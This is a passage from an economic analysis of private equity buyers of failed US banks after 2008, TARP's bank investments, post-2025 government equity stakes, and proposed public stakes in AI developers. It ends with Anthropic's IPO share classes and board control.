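To get around this problem, Johnston-Ross and colleagues used the FDIC's confidential bid records to find auctions in which a consortium and an existing bank made the two best offers, and the offers differed by less than 5 percent of the failed bank's assets. Suppose a failed bank has $400 million in assets, and a consortium's bid would cost the FDIC $80 million while an existing bank's would cost it $90 million. The consortium wins, but the gap is only 2.5 percent of assets, and the existing bank would have won if it had been slightly more optimistic about the loans.

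The researchers found 48 such auctions, of which private equity won 25 and existing banks won 23. If luck largely decided who won, later differences between the two groups should come from the owners and not from the banks they chose. The researchers also compared only branches and counties in the same state whose banks had failed in the same year, so a general recovery should have helped both groups.

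Before the sales, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 20 characteristics, including capital, types of loans and local employment. But with only 48 banks, a difference has to be large to be statistically significant. For example, repossessed property made up 7.7 percent of assets at the banks private equity won and 5.1 percent at the others, which probably put private equity at a disadvantage.

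Some of the wins were also not very narrow. For a bank with $400 million in assets, a gap of 5 percent is $20 million, half the capital that the FDIC required private buyers to hold. The researchers knew only whether each gap was below 5 percent, between 5 and 10 percent, or above 10 percent, so they could not check whether the results held for gaps much smaller than 5 percent.

Johnston-Ross, Ma and Puri, in *Online Appendix for Private Equity and Financial Stability*, the article's appendix, repeat the branch and deposit figures of their 2021 working paper. The figures below for local lending, jobs and income come from the working paper. Each one is the difference between private equity's purchases and those of existing banks after three years:

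| Outcome | Close auctions | All purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a branch closed | 14.8 points lower | 7.2 points lower |
| Chance that a branch closed and the buyer left the county | 7.0 points lower | 2.7 points lower |
| Growth in deposits | 35.6 points higher | 21.4 points higher |
| Growth in the number of small-business loans | 32.0 points higher | 12.5 points higher |
| Growth in the amount of small-business loans | 15.4 points higher | 7.7 points higher |
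| Change in the interest rate on those loans | 0.32 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Growth in employment | 6.5 points higher | 3.9 points higher |
| Growth in total personal income | 1.5 points higher | 1.1 points higher |

All the differences are smaller in the full set of purchases. The researchers think this is because private equity bought weaker banks, which would make its advantage look smaller than it was. Chance may also have exaggerated the results in the much smaller group of close auctions. When the researchers raised the limit for a close auction to 10 percent of assets, the difference in branch closures fell to 11.5 points and the difference in deposit growth to 26.8 points.

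### Branches and deposits

About a fifth of the branches in the close auctions shut within three years. Existing banks closed more of them than private equity buyers did. Some existing banks already had a branch nearby, which could explain part of the difference, but Johnston-Ross and colleagues still found a gap of 13.7 points when they left out closures with another branch nearby. Existing banks were also more likely to leave a county completely, which overlapping branches cannot explain.

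Deposits grew at about the same rate under both kinds of owner in the first year, and the growth rates differed only later. The figures cover only counties where the buyer kept at least one branch. Existing banks withdrew from more counties, so including those counties would probably have widened the difference.

Branches owned by private equity attracted some of this money by offering about 0.10 percentage points more interest on new deposits, when the average rate was 1.16 percent. The researchers attribute about 45 percent of the deposit gain to higher rates, 10 percent to keeping branches open and the rest to greater skill at attracting deposits.

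This breakdown looks unreliable. The researchers used another study's estimate of how depositors respond to interest rates, which implies that the higher rates would raise a bank's share of local deposits by about 1.7 percent. They compared this with a gain of 3.8, but that gain appears to be in percentage points. If a bank's share rose from 10 to 13.8 percent, it grew by 38 percent, and higher rates would explain only about a twentieth of that growth. In that case, private equity's advantage came mostly from something the study did not measure.

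### Local lending and jobs

The lending figures cover loans backed by the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that guarantees part of what a bank lends to a small firm. They include every lender's loans in a county, not only those of the bank that changed hands. In the close auctions, the number of loans grew 32 points faster where private equity had bought the failed bank, and the average loan also seems to have grown faster, yet the total amount lent grew only 15 points faster. Because these estimates are inconsistent, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

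Consistent with this, loans that banks reported under the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires them to serve their local areas, rose more than twice as much per branch at banks owned by private equity as at other buyers of failed banks. This comparison does not adjust for differences between the banks.

Employment grew 6.5 points faster over three years in counties where private equity had bought a failed bank. That is a surprisingly large difference, because one failed bank is usually a small part of a county's economy. The margin of error runs from about 1 to 12 points. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because 6.5 percent more jobs would normally add more than 1.5 percent to a county's total income.

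Existing banks may also have set a low standard for comparison. *Fighting Failure* (Ivanov and Karolyi, 2021) found that when regulators closed or sold distressed banks, growth in employment and in the number of businesses fell by as much as six percentage points, mainly in small and less urban counties. Lending to small firms also dropped sharply. The paper concluded that large banks cut off many of the small businesses that had borrowed from the banks they took over. If so, private equity may have helped borrowers mainly by avoiding the damage the alternative buyer would have done, rather than by improving local economies.

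### How much the FDIC saved

Johnston-Ross and colleagues estimate that private equity's bids saved the FDIC $3.63 billion. They replaced each winning private equity bid with the outcome that would have followed without it:

- For 37 banks, an existing bank had made the next-best acceptable offer. Selling to those banks would have cost the FDIC another $2.34 billion.
- For 25 banks, no existing bank had offered more than the FDIC could expect from liquidation. Liquidating them would have cost another $1.29 billion.

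The FDIC liquidated 25 failed banks in the same years, so without private equity buyers that number might have doubled. The total saving was about 5 percent of the $73 billion that bank failures cost the insurance fund in the crisis.

The sale of BankUnited may account for more than a quarter of the $3.63 billion saving, based on Subramanian's estimate that the two best offers for the bank were $1 billion apart. The FDIC sold BankUnited three months before it adopted its conditions for private buyers.

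The calculation assumes that existing banks would have made the same bids if private equity had stayed away. The researchers think banks would have offered less without that competition, so the real saving would be higher. But the FDIC might have found new bidders for some of the 25 banks by waiting or changing the terms. The figures are the FDIC's estimates at the time of each auction, and its actual costs depended on how the loans turned out.

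The FDIC staff study by French and colleagues (2021) reached almost the same answer:

| | Johnston-Ross and colleagues | French and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed banks bought | 62 | 60 |
| Buyers | 19 consortia | 17 acquiring banks |
| Banks that would have faced liquidation | 25 | 24 |
| Saving to the FDIC | $3.63 billion | $3.3 billion |

The counts differ because Johnston-Ross and colleagues included any nonbank group that got a charter in order to bid, even if the FDIC's 2009 conditions would not have applied to it. Their total includes a community development bank owned largely by institutional investors and two small banks bought mainly by family offices.

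French and colleagues put the total cost of the 60 failures they studied at $21.3 billion, compared with $24.6 billion if private equity had not bid. Both studies used FDIC data, and Emily Johnston-Ross, an FDIC economist, helped supply the data for the staff study, so the two are not independent checks on each other. The FDIC also had an interest in a favorable verdict on its own sales. But its staff did not invent these figures afterwards, because the FDIC has to estimate the cost of every bid to choose a winner.

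### Investors' profits and loss sharing

Johnston-Ross and colleagues estimate that investors in these deals roughly doubled their money and earned about 12 percent a year, while private equity funds started around the same time earned less than 8 percent. The recovery after 2009 helped both, so it cannot explain the whole difference. The estimate compares the money each consortium raised with the price at which it sold, so it may leave out a group that liquidated its bank.

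These returns suggest that the FDIC sold some banks cheaply. Investors put in roughly $5.4 billion and sold after an average of six and a half years. At 12 percent a year, their money would have grown to about $11.3 billion. At 8 percent, the return they could have expected elsewhere, it would have grown to $8.9 billion, or perhaps $2.4 billion less. Part of that difference compensated them for risk, since nobody knew in 2009 that property prices would recover. More competition for the banks might have brought the FDIC some of the rest.

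BankUnited drew the most criticism. French and colleagues acknowledge that a sale can look expensive for the insurance fund in hindsight, and give BankUnited as their example. They cite a Wall Street Journal article from January 2011, 20 months after the purchase, headlined "BankUnited IPO: Who Got Rich?" The large profits show that the bank turned out to be worth far more than the investors paid, but not that the FDIC turned down a better price, because TD Bank had offered less.

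Critics also objected that private equity firms profited while the FDIC covered many of the losses. Loss sharing was more common in private equity deals, partly because these firms bought banks with worse loans. The FDIC counted the expected loss-sharing payments when it compared bids, so a buyer that wanted more protection had to offer a better price. The remaining risk was that private equity firms would manage the loans carelessly and leave the FDIC to cover the losses.

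To test this, Johnston-Ross and colleagues compared losses on the protected loans in 304 sales. After adjusting for the banks' condition, they found almost no difference between private equity and other buyers. The evidence from close auctions is much weaker. Only 38 of the banks sold that way had loss sharing, and the margin of error for the difference in loss rates runs from 8 percentage points lower under private equity to 17 points higher.

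### OneWest's foreclosures

A different kind of criticism concerns harm to customers. Deficient foreclosure practices led to a 2011 order against OneWest's holding company. OneWest's loss-sharing agreement could have weakened its incentive to avoid a costly foreclosure, but only after large losses. If a foreclosure lost $50,000 more than lowering the borrower's monthly payments, OneWest would bear the whole $50,000 while losses on the protected loans were below 20 percent, but only $2,500 once they passed 30 percent. An existing bank with the same agreement would have had the same incentive.

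We can learn little about OneWest from the main study. It measured branches, deposits, lending and local incomes, and a bank can do well on all of these while treating borrowers in default badly. The 25 banks that private equity narrowly won also typically had about $350 million in assets, and their sizes varied too little for IndyMac to have been among them. The strongest evidence therefore comes from small banks, although most of the assets that consortia bought were in a few large ones. Purchases made in 2009, including IndyMac and BankUnited, account for 58 percent of those assets.

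### Exits and failures

By early 2020, other banks had bought 15 of the consortia's 19 banks, and two had sold shares to the public. Only one was still running under its original owners. Of the 225 existing banks that had bought failed banks, 158 were still operating under the same ownership. The private equity investors clearly did not intend to stay, but they held their banks for an average of six and a half years, more than twice as long as the three years covered by the FDIC's ban on early sales.

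The sales also returned many of these banks to ordinary ownership. Nine of the 15 buyers already had branches in the same areas, so they were the kind of bank that might have bought the failed banks originally, if healthy enough at the time. The consortia's banks had often expanded before they were sold. The 17 in the staff study bought 38 open banks with $22.6 billion in assets.

One venture, CertusBank, went badly. It bought five failed banks between 2011 and 2013, then gave up its deposit insurance in 2015 and liquidated itself. French and colleagues call this voluntary and do not count it as a failure, because the FDIC gave no assistance. Johnston-Ross and colleagues, apparently describing the same bank, write that its insurance ended because of unsound banking practices. The investors' capital seems to have absorbed the losses, which is the purpose of a capital requirement, but the case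 reflects poorly on the decision to approve the bank's owners.

The absence of failures among the 17 banks is weak evidence about how risky they were. Even if each had faced a 10 percent chance of failing, there would have been a one-in-six chance that none did. Among the other buyers, only two of the 225 existing banks had closed by 2020, in a decade when property prices rose and bank failures became rare.

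### Risk at banks that had not failed

Private equity also bought stakes in banks that were still open, usually too small to give it control. French and colleagues, summarizing the 2018 study by DeYoung, Kowalik and Torna, report that the 79 publicly traded companies that received private equity money seemed to take more risk and earn higher returns than similar banks.

This could cost the FDIC money, because it bears the losses that exceed a bank's capital. But it is unclear whether the investors chose the risk. The typical investor had a small stake and one director, which would rarely have been enough to set a bank's strategy. Funds looking for high returns may have picked banks that already took more risk. If the funds pushed for more risk, that would weaken the case for the Federal Reserve's 2008 policy, which gave minority investors more freedom to press their views without a duty to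 support the bank.

The failed banks that consortia took over became safer in at least one respect. Construction loans, which had ruined many banks in the crisis, fell from 19 to 9 percent of their lending in three years, while loans to businesses rose from 11 to 21 percent. The banks do not appear to have been betting on another property boom, but business loans can also go bad, so these changes do not prove that the banks were safe.

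### Every buyer had passed vetting

Regulators had checked the owners, managers, business plans and finances of every consortium that bought a bank. The buyers' good record could mean that vetting kept out bad owners, or that few bad owners tried to buy banks. Suppose 30 groups want to buy failed banks. In one case, 10 of them are reckless, and regulators identify and refuse all 10. In the other, all 30 are competent, and regulators refuse 10 by mistake. In both cases, 20 groups buy banks and do well, so studying only those 20 would not show whether vetting was essential or only deprived the FDIC of competent bidders.

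The quality of the managers raises the same difficulty. All 19 chief executives came from commercial banking, with an average of 29 years' experience, and more than half had already run a bank. None came directly from a private equity firm. Johnston-Ross and colleagues suggest that this expertise helps explain the results. Investors had good reason to hire such people because their own money was at stake, but they also knew that the FDIC rejected groups with weak managers.

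Most buyers also had to hold extra capital. In the staff study's list, 52 of the 60 purchases came after the FDIC adopted its 10 percent capital rule in August 2009. The existing banks bidding against them could hold about half as much, and many had bad loans of their own. A bank with more capital can more easily keep branches open and keep lending, so part of private equity's advantage may have come from the rule rather than the owners. Comparing close auctions cannot separate the two effects, because a bank's capital requirement depended on who won.

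The results weaken the argument that private equity should be excluded altogether because it ruins the banks it buys. Funds that had passed vetting, held plenty of capital and mostly owned less than a quarter of a bank each did not generally do so. The results are much weaker evidence about a single fund with full control, because few consortia gave any one investor that much power.

French and colleagues credited the good outcomes to the FDIC's careful approach. Five years later the FDIC withdrew the conditions it had imposed as part of that approach. The record is compatible with both imposing the conditions and withdrawing them. Results from banks bought without the special capital rule may eventually show how much the extra capital mattered, but not how banks would do without vetting, because their buyers still have to pass the ordinary checks.

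## Government shares when private capital stays away

The US Treasury became the largest new investor in American banks during the crisis, and it did not need any bank regulator's approval as an owner. Starting in October 2008, it invested about $245 billion in banks, roughly 45 times what private equity consortia put into the failed banks they bought. Most of its shares carried no ordinary votes, so on paper it was a passive investor of the kind the control rules had always allowed.

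### The Capital Purchase Program

In October 2008 Congress authorized $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)* (2011), most of the debate had been about buying bad mortgage assets from the banks. The Treasury instead bought shares in the banks through the Capital Purchase Program. Selling new shares adds to a bank's capital dollar for dollar, whereas selling a bad loan at a fair price only exchanges the loan for cash.

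The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called in the heads of nine large banking groups on October 13 and pressed all of them to take part, whether or not they wanted the money. Those nine accounted for $125 billion. In the end 707 institutions sold the Treasury $204.9 billion of shares and similar securities. The standard terms for a listed bank were:

- preferred shares worth 1 to 3 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion;
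- an annual dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that;
- ten-year warrants to buy common shares worth 15 percent of the investment;
- no increase in the common dividend, and almost no share buybacks, for three years without the Treasury's consent;
- limits on top executives' pay, including a ban on large severance payments.

The preferred shares carried voting rights only on matters that affected their own rights, such as creating a new class of shares ranking above them. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could elect two directors. The Treasury also agreed not to vote any common shares it acquired through the warrants. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), Congress wanted the warrants so that taxpayers would share in the gains if the banks recovered.

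These terms were much cheaper for a bank than private money. Goldman Sachs took $10 billion from the Treasury a month after it sold preferred shares to Berkshire Hathaway, and the two deals compare as follows:

| For each $1 billion invested | Treasury | Berkshire Hathaway |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividend | $50 million, rising to $90 million after five years | $100 million |
| Common shares it could buy with its warrants | $150 million | $1 billion |

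The government limited managers' pay, which Berkshire had not done. Congress tightened these limits in February 2009 and made it easier for banks to repay early, which gave managers a personal reason to look for private money.

### The Citigroup conversion

Citigroup and Bank of America needed more than the standard program offered. Each received $45 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. turns a $12-billion profit on Citigroup bailout* (2010). That was $25 billion under the Capital Purchase Program and $20 billion under a second program, which charged 8 percent. The government also agreed to share losses on about $301 billion of Citigroup's assets.

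By early 2009 investors were worried about Citigroup's common equity, the layer of capital that takes losses first. Preferred shares did little to reassure them, because the bank still had to pay dividends on those shares before paying common shareholders anything. In July 2009 the Treasury therefore exchanged its first $25 billion of preferred shares for about 7.7 billion common shares at $3.25 each, the same price GIC and Kuwait received. Citigroup got no new cash, but the Treasury gave up $1.25 billion a year in dividends and its place ahead of the common shareholders.

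The exchange left the Treasury with 33.6 percent of Citigroup's common shares, according to *Treasury Prepares Citigroup Exit Plan*. That stake made the Treasury by far the largest shareholder. A company with that many votes would have become a bank holding company, but the Bank Holding Company Act does not cover governments.

The Treasury limited its own power instead. It kept the right to vote as it chose on directors, mergers and other major transactions, new share issues and changes to the company's charter. It agreed to vote its shares on all other matters in the same proportions as the other shareholders voted theirs. This left the Treasury with more power than Morgan Stanley had kept under its passivity commitments at Herald National Bank.

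Votes were a minor part of the government's influence over Citigroup. From June 2009, a Treasury official had to approve the pay of top employees at firms that had received exceptional help, including Citigroup and Bank of America. That power came from legislation, so it would have existed even if the Treasury had owned no common shares. From 2011, the Treasury did use its shareholder rights to elect directors at a few of the smaller banks that had missed dividend payments.

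### What the Treasury earned

Citigroup and Bank of America each repaid their extra $20 billion in December 2009. The loss-sharing agreement with Citigroup ended without losses, and the U.S. Treasury (2010) reported that it and the FDIC kept $5.2 billion of securities Citigroup had provided for the protection. The Treasury sold its Citigroup common shares during 2010, the last 2.4 billion of them at $4.35 each. Barr (2010) reported in *Treasury gets $12 billion Citi windfall* that the government received a total of $57 billion for its $45 billion.

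The Capital Purchase Program as a whole also made money. By the end of February 2016, the Treasury had received $226.7 billion, almost $22 billion more than it had paid out, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. *The Legacy of TARP’s Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2018) reports $12.1 billion from dividends and interest and $8 billion from warrants. Much of the rest was probably the gain on Citigroup's common shares.

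The Treasury could have made a profit and still charged too little for the risk. A gain of $22 billion on $204.9 billion is about 11 percent. If the average dollar was outstanding for two years, the Treasury earned a little over 5 percent a year, around half of what Berkshire received in dividends alone. The profit on Citigroup also depended on a recovery that nobody could count on. Citigroup's shares briefly traded below $1 in March 2009, and at that price the Treasury's 7.7 billion shares would have been worth less than $8 billion.

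In January 2010, however, TARP's special inspector general, SIGTARP (2010), concluded that the program had not met its stated goal of getting banks to lend more. The contracts set no lending targets, and the government, as a shareholder without votes, had no other direct way to impose them.

### Whether public money replaced private money that vetting had kept out

The terms of the Treasury's program are evidence that ownership rules did not drive private investors away from the largest banks. The Treasury asked for no control, so a private investor could have bought much the same preferred shares without becoming a bank holding company. If the rules had driven investors away, the Treasury's $245 billion would be part of the cost of vetting.

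A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $8 billion of equity in its accounts could have received at most $3 billion from the program, which would have been 27 percent of its total equity after the purchase. For a private investor with few votes, that share would have been within the one-third cap of September 2008 but slightly over the old 25 percent cap.

Private investors stayed away because they demanded far better terms than the Treasury did, and debt overhang made the banks' existing shareholders reluctant to accept the investors' terms. A government can overcome this reluctance by paying more for the shares than they are worth. It can also raise the money much faster than private equity funds, which together could not have put $125 billion into nine companies within weeks.

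The recovery of private investment supports the same conclusion. By the end of 2009 banks had repaid $165 billion, two-thirds of what TARP had invested in them. Citigroup and Bank of America each sold roughly $20 billion of new shares and similar securities that December to help fund their repayments. Private capital had returned to firms that "appeared to be on the verge of collapse", in SIGTARP's words, although the law on bank ownership had barely changed since September 2008. Investors had become less afraid of further losses, and the government's investment had helped to reassure them.

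The effect of the control rules is harder to judge for small banks. More than 600 of the 707 institutions were still in the program when the Treasury closed it to new applicants at the end of 2009. The rules matter more to a small bank because it cannot easily sell shares to the public and often depends on one or two large investors. But many of these banks also had bad property loans, which would have deterred investors under any rules. When the Treasury began auctioning its holdings in small banks in 2012, private investors bought them, often for less than the government had paid. They were evidently willing to own bank shares without control if the price was low enough.

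Public money may also have kept some private investors out. The hope of a rescue had already made banks less willing to accept private offers, and once the program opened, private funds had to compete with government capital at a 5 percent dividend. Investors also had reason to fear the government as a future co-owner. When it took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, their preferred shareholders lost almost everything. Anyone buying a bank's preferred shares that autumn had to consider that it could happen again.

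The Treasury tried to limit this effect. A bank could cancel half of the government's warrants if, by the end of 2009, it raised as much new equity from private investors as it had taken from the government. Once the government had invested, private investors could also be more confident that a large bank would survive. Rescued banks had attracted private capital again by the spring of 2010, according to the inspector general's *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2010). Nobody has separated the money that the program drew in from the money it displaced.

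### Intel and other government stakes since 2025

The US government invested in the banks in response to an emergency, and the Treasury described its goal in selling its Citigroup shares as "getting the government out of the business of owning stakes in private companies." Since 2025 the government has taken stakes in companies again, without a financial crisis.

The US government's largest investment is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. Ehsan (2026) calculated in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that the shares were worth about $40.6 billion at the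 end of October 2026.

Intel's terms resemble those that sovereign wealth funds accepted from American banks in 2007. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the government has no director and no special right to information, and that it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. That promise limits the government but strengthens Intel's management. If 9.9 percent of the votes always go to the board, its opponents need more than 55 percent of the remaining votes to win a majority.

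The purchase gave Intel less new capital than the purchase price, because the government paid with money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing, and from a related defense program. Intel had expected to receive much of this money as grants. It gained looser conditions, because the deal also removed the government's right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it.

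Other deals show how loosely money, shares and control are connected:

| Company | What the government provided | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials (rare earths) | $400 million | Preferred shares paying 7 percent, and warrants; about 15 percent of the company if it converts everything |
| GlobalFoundries (chips) | A plan under which Japan finances two plants with up to $21 billion | About 4 percent, on top of an earlier 3 percent |
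| Helion, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and two others | Up to $389 million in research awards | Nonvoting minority stakes |
| U.S. Steel | Approval of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel | A "golden share", which carries special veto rights |

The government gained power over U.S. Steel without investing in it. When it vetted the company's new owner, it made rights for itself a condition of approval.

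No agency publishes a full list of these stakes. In October 2026 an analyst at the Cato Institute counted 40, some of them not yet final, while the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, counted 43. In June, CFR's total was $26.5 billion across 29 deals, and its *Washington's Growing Portfolio* attributed 16 of them to the Department of Commerce. The usual justification is security of supply. According to CFR's *How the Government Invests*, nine of the first 16 deals were in critical minerals, after China restricted exports of rare earths.

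The legal basis for buying shares is weaker than it was in 2008, when Congress voted for TARP. Roytburg reports that only one of the four agencies involved, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority to own shares, and Congress designed that authority for projects abroad. In CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from summer 2026, Rebecca Patterson and Sebastian Mallaby discuss a lawsuit challenging the government's purchase of Intel shares on the ground that it needed Congress's approval. They also mention a House bill that would authorize such investments.

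### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading AI developers. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). No legal mechanism for taking such stakes existed at the time, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

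OpenAI made its own offer within weeks. Under its preliminary plan, the leading American developers would each give 5 percent of their shares to a single government fund. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. The fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), the talks were at an early stage and a deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

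Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and could use the fund's votes to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One would have to be an expert in AI safety, according to a summary of the bill. Sanders's essay *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also called for equal government representation on each company's board. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes.

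Neither proposal would supply capital, because the government would apparently pay nothing for its shares. The cost would fall on the other shareholders. If a company issues enough new shares to give the government 5 percent, an investor with 10 percent drops to 9.5 percent. If the government gets half, the same investor drops to 5 percent.

The Sanders tax could therefore make it harder for younger companies to raise money. It would apply to any AI company once its yearly sales reached $200 million. Suppose an investor would normally pay $100 million for 10 percent of a start-up that it expects to reach that level. To own 10 percent after the tax, the investor would need to buy 20 percent now, so it would pay about half as much per share. The tax would lower the price every investor was willing to pay, whereas a vetting rule might only keep some investors out.

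### The state as a shareholder

Supporters of public stakes want citizens to share in the gains from AI. If AI makes capital more valuable and labor less so, most of the benefit will go to people who already own shares. In the United States, the bottom half of households own about 2.5 percent of all wealth, according to Mallaby. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. Taxes on profits would also share the gains, without making the government an owner, but a fast-growing company can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars for years before it has profits to tax. Shares give the public a claim on that value from the start.

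Governments can also be more patient than private equity funds. The bank program had no deadline for selling the shares, and 16 institutions were still in it more than seven years after it began. Most of those were weak banks, though, and an owner with no need to sell can keep a failing company going.

Patience is only useful if the government puts money in, so it is a poor argument for OpenAI's plan. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI made the offer to signal to investors that the government would steer contracts to it and keep it from failing. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, similarly suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own lack of profits. If investors expected such protection, they would supply capital more cheaply, but they would also have less reason to care about the risks a company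 took.

The main argument against public stakes is that the government also regulates the developers. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model to approved partners, and it held up Anthropic's most advanced models with export controls. If it had owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, a decision that moved OpenAI's value by a tenth would have changed the value of the public's stake by more than $4 billion. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the reason to favor one over another, but they would also give the government a financial interest in the whole industry's growth, and so in weaker safety rules.

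Bank law deals with conflicts like these by vetting the owner, but no outside body can refuse the government as a shareholder or examine its motives. In 2008 Congress partly made up for this by giving TARP a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. The stakes the government has bought since 2025 have no equivalent oversight. Roytburg also reports that accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, after the government's investment had raised the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by the president's children holds the assets.

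The Sanders bill has more safeguards. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and all would have to meet conflict-of-interest standards, so the Senate would in effect vet the people who cast the public's votes. But the commission would own half of each of several competing companies, so it could make them all slow down if a technology looked dangerous, which no private shareholder could do. It could also impose one political view on all of them. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that putting the government in the boardroom would distort incentives and slow innovation.

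A fund without votes would avoid much of this, but Intel's experience suggests the government would still have influence. According to Mallaby, who cites The New York Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Any shareholder could make such calls, but few of those companies could safely ignore one from the official in charge of export controls.

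The Treasury sold its last Citigroup shares 26 months after its first investment in the bank. The government has set no end date for its newer holdings. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, has said they are "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", which implies that the government means to keep them.

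## How frontier AI developers raise money and what votes they sell

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised more than twenty times as much in one week as private equity consortia had put into failed banks after 2008. The buyers did not get enough votes to choose even one director, and the founders' voting power rose that week. Outside investors also have not gained control of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, which owns xAI.

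### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic (2026) sold two kinds of shares, both at $83. The public bought $93.5 billion of Class A shares, which carry one vote each. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, so Anthropic received $91.6 billion. In a private sale, seven of its suppliers and other chip companies bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. The public sale was the largest stock market debut ever by initial proceeds, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

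The public buyers got about 8.4 percent of the equity but a smaller part of the vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds the Class F share, which has no claim on profits.

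Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares. The seven companies, Amazon, and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about 4.8 billion of them as Class N, which leaves at most 8.6 billion Class A shares. The 1.127 billion shares in the public offering are therefore about 13 percent of Class A. Since Class A has just under half of the general votes, the buyers have about 6.5 percent of those votes.

Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

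### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' special share is enough to decide all three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. Existing trustees choose new ones, so neither the founders' special share nor the public's shares carry a vote on their selection.

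*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the special share votes. If no four agree, the share follows the split among Class A votes, and the public could then decide the result. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. By the count above, these shares give them another 10 percent of the general votes, so they hold about 60 percent of those votes with about 13 percent of the equity.

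Investors had slightly more power before the offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a board on which holders of voting preferred shares elected one director. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, and investors lost their guaranteed seat when it later sought more money from the public.

The trust's majority may be less secure than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. But even if Mowshowitz is right, this power belongs to insiders and gives outside investors no control.

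Investors could gain votes later without buying more shares. The special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company. Class A would then have all the general votes, so an investor with 16 percent of Class A would go from about 8 to 16 percent of the general votes. According to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the founders can delay this by naming confidential successors in order of preference.

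### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, rent it computing power and sell rival AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, all in Class N shares. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including its part of the November sale.

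Amazon may come to own much more of Anthropic, because it lent the company $6.2 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the notes convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Most have not converted because the contract stops conversion when Amazon's stake reaches 12 percent. Without that cap, Amazon would own 23.6 percent. Amazon already owns 14.6 percent of the shares outstanding, so the contract evidently uses a larger share count than the prospectus does. Whether a holding crosses a threshold can therefore depend on which shares the rule counts.

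The private sale in November brought in seven companies:

| Buyer | Amount paid | Stake after the sale | Link to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 13.4% | Cloud computing and chips |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 0.9% | Chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 0.2% | Chips |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 0.1% | Leased computing equipment and loans |
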